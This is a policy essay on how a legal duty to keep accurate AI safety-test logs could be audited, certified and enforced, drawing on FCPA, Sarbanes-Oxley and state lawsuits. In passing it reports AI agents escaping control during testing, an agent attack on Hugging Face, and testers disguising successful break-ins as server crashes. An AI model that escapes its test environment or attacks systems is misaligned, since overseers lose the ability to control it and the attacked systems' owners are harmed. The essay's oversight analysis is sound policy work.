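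Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships are harder to regulate in such a small field. Revocable access is easier to address, because a statute could require developers to admit auditors and forbid them to dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

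### Who writes the standards, and who pays the auditor

Audits of financial controls have agreed standards, but an auditor of release controls would have little to work from except the developer's own policy. The Illinois law has made this problem urgent. The Chicago Tribune complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the state has ordered an audit by a profession that does not exist.

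Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants an independent board to write the standards and outside auditors to apply them. He thinks the companies already have many of the necessary procedures. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But they lack an outsider to confirm that they followed their own process. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes giving the job to a federal agency because, since a Supreme Court decision in June, the president can dismiss the head of almost any such agency at will.

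His model is the board that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession founded its predecessor in 1973 and ran it until 2001, when a reform separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board but no other power. The design is attractive, but independence took 28 years, and the board had centuries of bookkeeping practice to draw on.

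Brundage and colleagues would instead copy the PCAOB, the body that inspects American auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would have to give final approval to its standards. Gadinis's objection applies to this proposal too, because a president who controlled the approving agency could weaken the standards. Brundage and colleagues would reduce that risk by letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

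Neither proposal settles who should choose and pay the auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that current proposals generally leave this to developers. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still be lenient to keep the client. This risk is greater when the auditor has few clients. Accountants commonly worry when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the Accord's six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each.

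The essay favors compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. This is an advantage over an audit, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers $1 billion of damage pays the same whether a model causes $1 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether, and they expect insurance to work better for ordinary accidents than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers would also need honest test records to set prices, so insurance would not remove the need for a records duty.

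Avani Desai (2026), who runs the technology assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper and less careful rivals. Both authors have a commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, and requiring accreditation would bring it business and keep out some competitors. Their criticism is still sound, because the signatories are due to hire their auditors by December 31 without any common rules on independence.

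### A signature for each release

Outside auditors can report that a company broke its own rules, but their reports don't make any executive personally liable. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) would add that liability. It argues that AI developers resemble companies before the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, because they report on their own products and no individual is liable for misrepresentation. It proposes copying the main parts of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act: certification by named people, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also forbid companies to shift blame for harm onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person.

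A chief executive could reasonably certify that, to her knowledge, the company followed its release controls, the system card matches the logs, and the card discloses every override. Nobody can honestly guarantee that a new model is safe, and if the law demanded such a guarantee, companies would either release nothing or sign meaningless statements. She should sign a certificate for each release, because an annual one could arrive months after a dangerous model had gone on sale. In the example, she would have had to tell the public on April 5 that she had overridden the company's criteria and that the model had succeeded in 5.2% of its attempts.

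Before signing, most chief executives would ask the head of safety for a similar statement, as SolarWinds' executives asked Timothy Brown for one on security. The head of safety would then want one from whoever ran the tests. Each of them would have a personal reason to ask about 60 missing runs.

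## Whether such a duty could be enforced

A chief executive who signs a false certificate has little to fear unless somebody can discover that it is false and take her to court. Effective enforcement requires that developers can tell what the duty requires, and that someone can discover violations and prove them without showing that the model was dangerous. An authority must also be willing to sue, the penalty must be large enough to matter to a company worth over $1 trillion, and the law must survive a constitutional challenge. The FCPA's history offers evidence on most of these points.

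### Rules a developer can follow

Developers would object that nobody can keep accurate records of "safety evaluations" when the term has no fixed definition. A company may use the same hacking task to train a model and later to test it, and its software may start thousands of runs overnight. Testers also lack agreed methods of measurement.

The draft duty avoids much of this difficulty because it requires only a history of the test. Most fields in that history, such as the start time and the hash of the weights, have one right answer whatever method the tester chose. The developer's own safety framework also largely determines which tests count. Doubts would remain about new kinds of test and about how much assurance is "reasonable" in the controls over releases.

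A Justice Department procedure could help with such doubts. A company can describe a payment it plans to make, and the department has 30 days to say whether the payment would conform to its policy on the bribery ban. The procedure does not cover the accounting provisions, and companies rarely use it, perhaps because asking draws attention to the payment. A developer would reveal much less by asking whether particular training runs count as tests.

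### Finding a false entry

A false test log is as hard for outsiders to detect as a bribe. According to JD Supra, the authorities usually learn of bribes because companies report themselves.

The Justice Department encourages companies to report their own crimes. Under a March 2026 policy, a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates and repairs the damage normally avoids prosecution, unless the misconduct was especially serious. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) describes the first case under the policy. Balt, a French maker of medical devices, had bribed a senior doctor at a public hospital. It gave up $1.2 million in gains, and the department prosecuted two individuals but not the company. An AI developer that reported 60 misdescribed test runs found by its own reviewer could receive similar treatment. But a company has little reason to report itself unless it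 thinks someone else might do so first. For a test log, that person would probably be an employee.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. It awarded over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It received about 27,000 tips that year, though two individuals sent some 12,000 of them. Awards had been much larger, at $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Awards depend on the SEC winning large cases, so a less active agency gives insiders less reason to come forward.

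An employee who reports a falsified danger score will get nothing from the SEC's whistleblower program unless the agency can connect the score to a securities violation. California's SB 53 offers no awards. Even if it matched the SEC's top rate of 30%, an award based on its maximum penalty would be $300,000, and an employee with several million dollars in company shares could lose more than that when the news came out. A reward program for safety records would need higher penalties or its own fund.

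Insiders also need protection from dismissal. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a violation of SEC rules. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of listed companies' contractors, which might include outside testing firms. But Section 806 does not protect someone who reports a danger that involves neither fraud nor a violation of SEC rules.

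SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If a tester recorded successful break-ins as "server crashes", a colleague on the safety team could safely report it, but a technician who knew that the servers had never crashed might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

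In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover employees and contractors at listed and unlisted companies. It would protect them when they report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure broke no law. Such broad protection would help enforce a records duty, because the people who run the servers may be the best witnesses.

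### Proving the record false

The SEC can win a records case without proving a bribe, and it has often done so. By JD Supra's count, at least four of its eight FCPA cases in 2012 involved accounting violations. Las Vegas Sands, a casino company, paid a consultant and others about $6 million to promote its plans in China and Macao, and could not properly account for the money. Corporate Compliance Insights' *The Asia-Pacific Top 10 FCPA Enforcement Actions of 2017* notes that the company paid fines over its records and controls, although neither the SEC nor the Justice Department charged it with bribery.

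A case against BHP Billiton, a mining company, came even closer to a dispute over a test log. BHP had invited guests to the 2008 Olympics, and its internal forms described some employees of state-owned companies as "customer" instead of "representative of government". According to JD Supra, the SEC treated these forms as books and records, although it did not allege that the company's accounts were wrong. A log entry such as "server crash" is a similarly short internal description and can be just as misleading.

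Under the draft duty, the state would only have to show that the server did not crash, so expert testimony that the model was harmless would be irrelevant. A crash leaves traces in other systems, such as error messages and gaps in the computing bill. The case would be simpler still if the developer had deleted the transcripts. Proving that a particular employee knew the entry was false would be harder. A developer might also object that such cases punish paperwork, since a false entry may have hurt nobody.

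The FCPA cases are weaker evidence than they look, because companies nearly always settle. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Official Discusses FCPA's Internal Controls* (2021) says that courts have hardly tested the SEC's view that the duty to maintain controls covers a company's whole compliance program. The Justice Department prefers settlements too. A&O Shearman's *DOJ and Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* describes a company that was charged with conspiracy to violate the FCPA and agreed to pay instead of going to trial. When prosecutors indicted the parent of the voting machine company Smartmatic in 2025, its lawyers pointed out that no company had faced an FCPA indictment for 15 years.

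Settlements leave the public unsure what happened. Until May 2026, the SEC required defendants that settled to agree not to deny its allegations publicly. Now that the SEC has dropped that condition, a company could pay a penalty over a false danger score and then publicly claim that the score was right. A safety law could require every settlement to include an agreed statement of which records were false.

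### Federal enforcers and the president

An agency's willingness to bring cases can change within weeks. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* reports averages of more than 40 Justice Department actions and 14 SEC actions a year from 2017 to 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. On February 10, 2025, three weeks into his second term, Trump ordered a 180-day pause in FCPA enforcement, citing American competitiveness.

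Enforcement resumed in June under new guidelines. The *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section year in review* lists the guidelines' four priorities: bribery that helps cartels, deprives American companies of fair competition, undermines national security, or involves large payments and efforts to hide them. The department brought seven actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, and declined to prosecute in one other case. This was the least activity WilmerHale had recorded since it began tracking cases in 2010. The department's FCPA unit has lost about a third of its prosecutors, according to Paul, Weiss.

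Trump addressed his order to the attorney general, but the SEC effectively paused FCPA enforcement too, according to DLA Piper. Jaeger reports that the SEC listed no FCPA cases for 2025, the first such year since 1999. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026), the agency disbanded its FCPA unit, had brought no new FCPA case by mid-July 2026, and kept closing old investigations without action.

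Prosecutions under the Act continued in 2026. A jury convicted a former coal executive of bribing Egyptian officials in February. In October a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty, more than 14 years after his employer had settled (Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026)). But both were criminal cases against individuals over bribes, so they do not show that anyone is enforcing the duty to keep accurate books on its own.

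The SEC's leaders have said that this duty is a low priority. In February 2026 its enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, said that books-and-records violations should generally not lead to enforcement cases unless they put investors or the market at risk or benefited the company, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). In April the SEC (2026) criticized its earlier leadership for bringing 95 cases, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had not preserved employees' messages, and said those cases had "identified no direct investor harm". A falsified danger score might not harm investors either. Ryan has since left, and a later commission may take a different view, but an agency that exists to protect investors will always have a reason to put other cases ahead of those about safety logs.

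Congress could assign enforcement to an agency with a different mission, but it can no longer easily protect that agency from the president. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* of June 29, 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without alleging misconduct, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for specified causes. The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. It reasoned that the commission's members serve under the president because the commission exercises executive powers when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. The SEC also has these powers.

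A president could stop a case against a friendly developer or encourage one against a critic. A duty with no materiality threshold makes selective enforcement easier, because almost every large company has an inaccurate record somewhere. Smartmatic's parent has asked a court to dismiss the case against it, arguing that prosecutors singled it out because of its role in the 2020 election and its lawsuits against Trump's allies. The government replies that the investigation began in 2018 under career prosecutors.

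Presidential control of the Justice Department does not rule out enforcement. The department has answered to the president throughout the FCPA's history and still brought dozens of cases in some years. A longer time limit for prosecution would let a later administration act on violations that an earlier one ignored. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to extend the FCPA's limit to ten years. An AI safety law with the same limit would need to require developers to keep their logs for at least ten years.

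The Justice Department can seek prison sentences, so it would be the natural authority for deliberate falsification, but careless record-keeping calls for a civil regulator. Gadinis lists three proposals for a new regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet agency, Senate majority leader John Thune wants an office that could block releases, and the Treasury wants an industry body supervised by one of its officials. All three would answer to an official whom the president can dismiss. The *Slaughter* decision left open whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal if they exercise no executive power. A body that only wrote standards might qualify, but someone else would have to bring the lawsuits.

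### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and they can sue companies that have no listed shares. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over harm to ChatGPT's users (SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, 15 states demanded answers from the company (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena in August.

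California sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it violated its own internal policies. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

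California's case against OpenAI illustrates how hard it is to investigate without a records duty, though no court has ruled on the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of every incident.

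If the draft duty had applied, California could have demanded the log of each of the 80 tests. A missing or false log would have been a violation in itself, and the state would not have had to convince a judge that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. OpenAI could still have contested the subpoena. State enforcement also has political risks, because most attorneys general are elected and benefit from suing an unpopular company. Congress could also override the states' laws.

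### Suits by shareholders

Investors can't sue to enforce the accounting provisions, because Congress did not give them an express right to do so and courts have refused to infer one. Shareholders can instead sue directors for failing to oversee the company, usually in Delaware, where most large AI developers are incorporated.

Directors rarely lose such cases, but two decisions made them take safety more seriously. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold contaminated products that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk so central to the business. Two years later, a lower court in Delaware allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed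 346 people. The directors settled for $237.5 million.

Model safety is probably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. But shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that directors either set up no real system of oversight or knowingly ignored warnings from the one they had. The White House Accord may make it harder to claim that there was no real system, because directors could point in court to the board committee the Accord calls for. A records duty would help shareholders show that directors knowingly ignored warnings. If a reviewer told the committee that testers had hidden successful runs, and the committee approved the release anyway, the evidence would be in the company's files.

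Shareholders may have trouble getting those files. In 2025 Delaware limited the documents they can inspect mainly to formal records such as board minutes, so they would usually be unable to get evaluation logs. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and Texas now lets listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Any damages would also go to the company rather than to people harmed by its model, just as Boeing's insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing.

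### Penalties a giant would notice

In 2024 companies paid an average of $142 million each in FCPA sanctions, according to FCPA Clearinghouse's *2024 FCPA Year in Review* (2025). The ten-year average was $181 million. Both averages include penalties for bribery, and a few large cases raise them. Three companies paid 81% of the 2024 total, and the other eight paid about $38 million each. For a company worth $1 trillion, $142 million is about 0.014% of its value.

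State penalties can look even smaller. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. But the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer laws, based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh. A records law that penalized each false record of a run separately could also produce large sums, since one evaluation may contain hundreds of runs.

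Large fines for small errors would be unfair, though, and a fixed amount that could ruin a start-up might have little effect on Microsoft. The EU accounts for the difference in size by setting the maximum fine as a share of turnover. A court order keeping a model off the market until the developer has repeated the tests and corrected the system card may be more effective still. If the model earns $1 billion a month, a two-week suspension would cost the developer nearly $500 million. Judges would probably reserve such orders for serious cases.

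Individuals have more to fear than their employers. A person who willfully violates the accounting provisions can face up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, while a company's fine is normally capped at $25 million. An engineer deciding whether to write "server crash" is more likely to think about a criminal record than about the company's share price. Charging individuals also fits the SEC's present policy, as about two-thirds of the stand-alone cases it brought in fiscal 2025 named at least one person.

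### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, but has much less freedom to demand opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech.

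A developer could argue that requiring it to report on "catastrophic risk" also forces it to take a position on a controversial subject. That argument is weaker against a test log, because the hash, the transcript and the number of excluded runs are facts about the company's own conduct, and the draft duty does not require the company to publish them. A rule that managers must record their reasons for a release is more open to this argument, although it too requires only a true account of what they did and why.

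Developers may also challenge such a duty as a threat to their trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The closest precedent for safety tests is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide case in which the Supreme Court held that a company's health and safety data could be its property. The government might therefore owe compensation if it published data that it had promised to keep secret, but it owed nothing for data that a company had submitted knowing that publication was possible. An AI law should therefore state from the start who may see the logs and what the regulator may publish.

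A law can also be unconstitutional if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, and the Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a requirement of knowledge can reduce the problem. This favors the draft duty, which punishes individuals only for knowing violations. A court might also narrow a term it found too broad instead of striking it down, as Judge Engelmayer narrowed "internal accounting controls" in the SolarWinds case.

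The Fifth Amendment is a limited obstacle to enforcement. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that the government could use a fruit wholesaler's sales records against him even though wartime price controls had required him to keep them, because the records served a legitimate regulatory purpose. The Court later refused to extend this reasoning to rules aimed mainly at people already suspected of crimes, such as illegal gamblers. Testing AI models is a lawful business, so a general duty to keep logs is much closer to the duty in *Shapiro*.

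A power to inspect records needs more careful drafting than a duty to keep them. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers. A regulator could meet this standard by demanding logs through a subpoena that the developer can contest, though California has found that this takes time.

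### Developers that never list

A duty that applied only to listed companies would not cover OpenAI, which was still preparing to list in August 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A private company with more than $10 million in assets must register its shares once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors. But employees who received their shares as pay generally do not count, so a developer can have thousands of employee shareholders and still not be covered by the Act.

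A listed company can also escape the duty by going private, since it can usually stop reporting to the SEC once a buyout leaves it with fewer than 300 shareholders of record. Few developers would give up access to public investors to avoid keeping test logs, but some might put off listing. Foreign companies may find it easier to delist. In August 2022, during a dispute over American inspections of Chinese companies' auditors, five large state-owned Chinese companies announced that they would delist from New York.

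The accounting provisions also contain a national security exemption. Under Section 13(b)(3), a company is not liable for acts it carries out in cooperation with a federal agency if the agency's head, acting with the president's authority, ordered them in a specific written directive. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send an annual summary to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2006 President George W. Bush assigned the power to grant that authority to the director of national intelligence.

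This exemption probably matters little to a tool wholesaler, but it could matter to AI developers because they sell to the military and the intelligence agencies. If a safety law copied it, a directive could excuse a developer from recording tests of the models most useful for hacking or warfare. It would be better to require the developer to make these records and keep them secret.

The duty could instead apply to any company that trains or offers a sufficiently powerful model, wherever its shares trade.

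| What triggers the duty | When a developer knows it is covered | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing in the US | When it lists | Stay private or list abroad |
| Computing power used in training | Usually before training begins | Train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers |
| Dangerous abilities | After it tests the model | Test badly or not at all |

A trigger based on ability matches the danger best, but it is circular, because a developer would have to run reliable tests to find out whether it must keep reliable records of them. Computing power is easier to measure and can be checked against the developer's bills, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years and fall below California's threshold soon afterward. A law could use computing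 power as the main trigger and let a regulator add smaller models that outside tests showed to be dangerous.

Neither trigger gives an American court much power over a developer with no American office. A Chinese company, for example, could publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The law could forbid American cloud companies from hosting the model unless its developer supplied the logs, but users could still run copies on their own computers.
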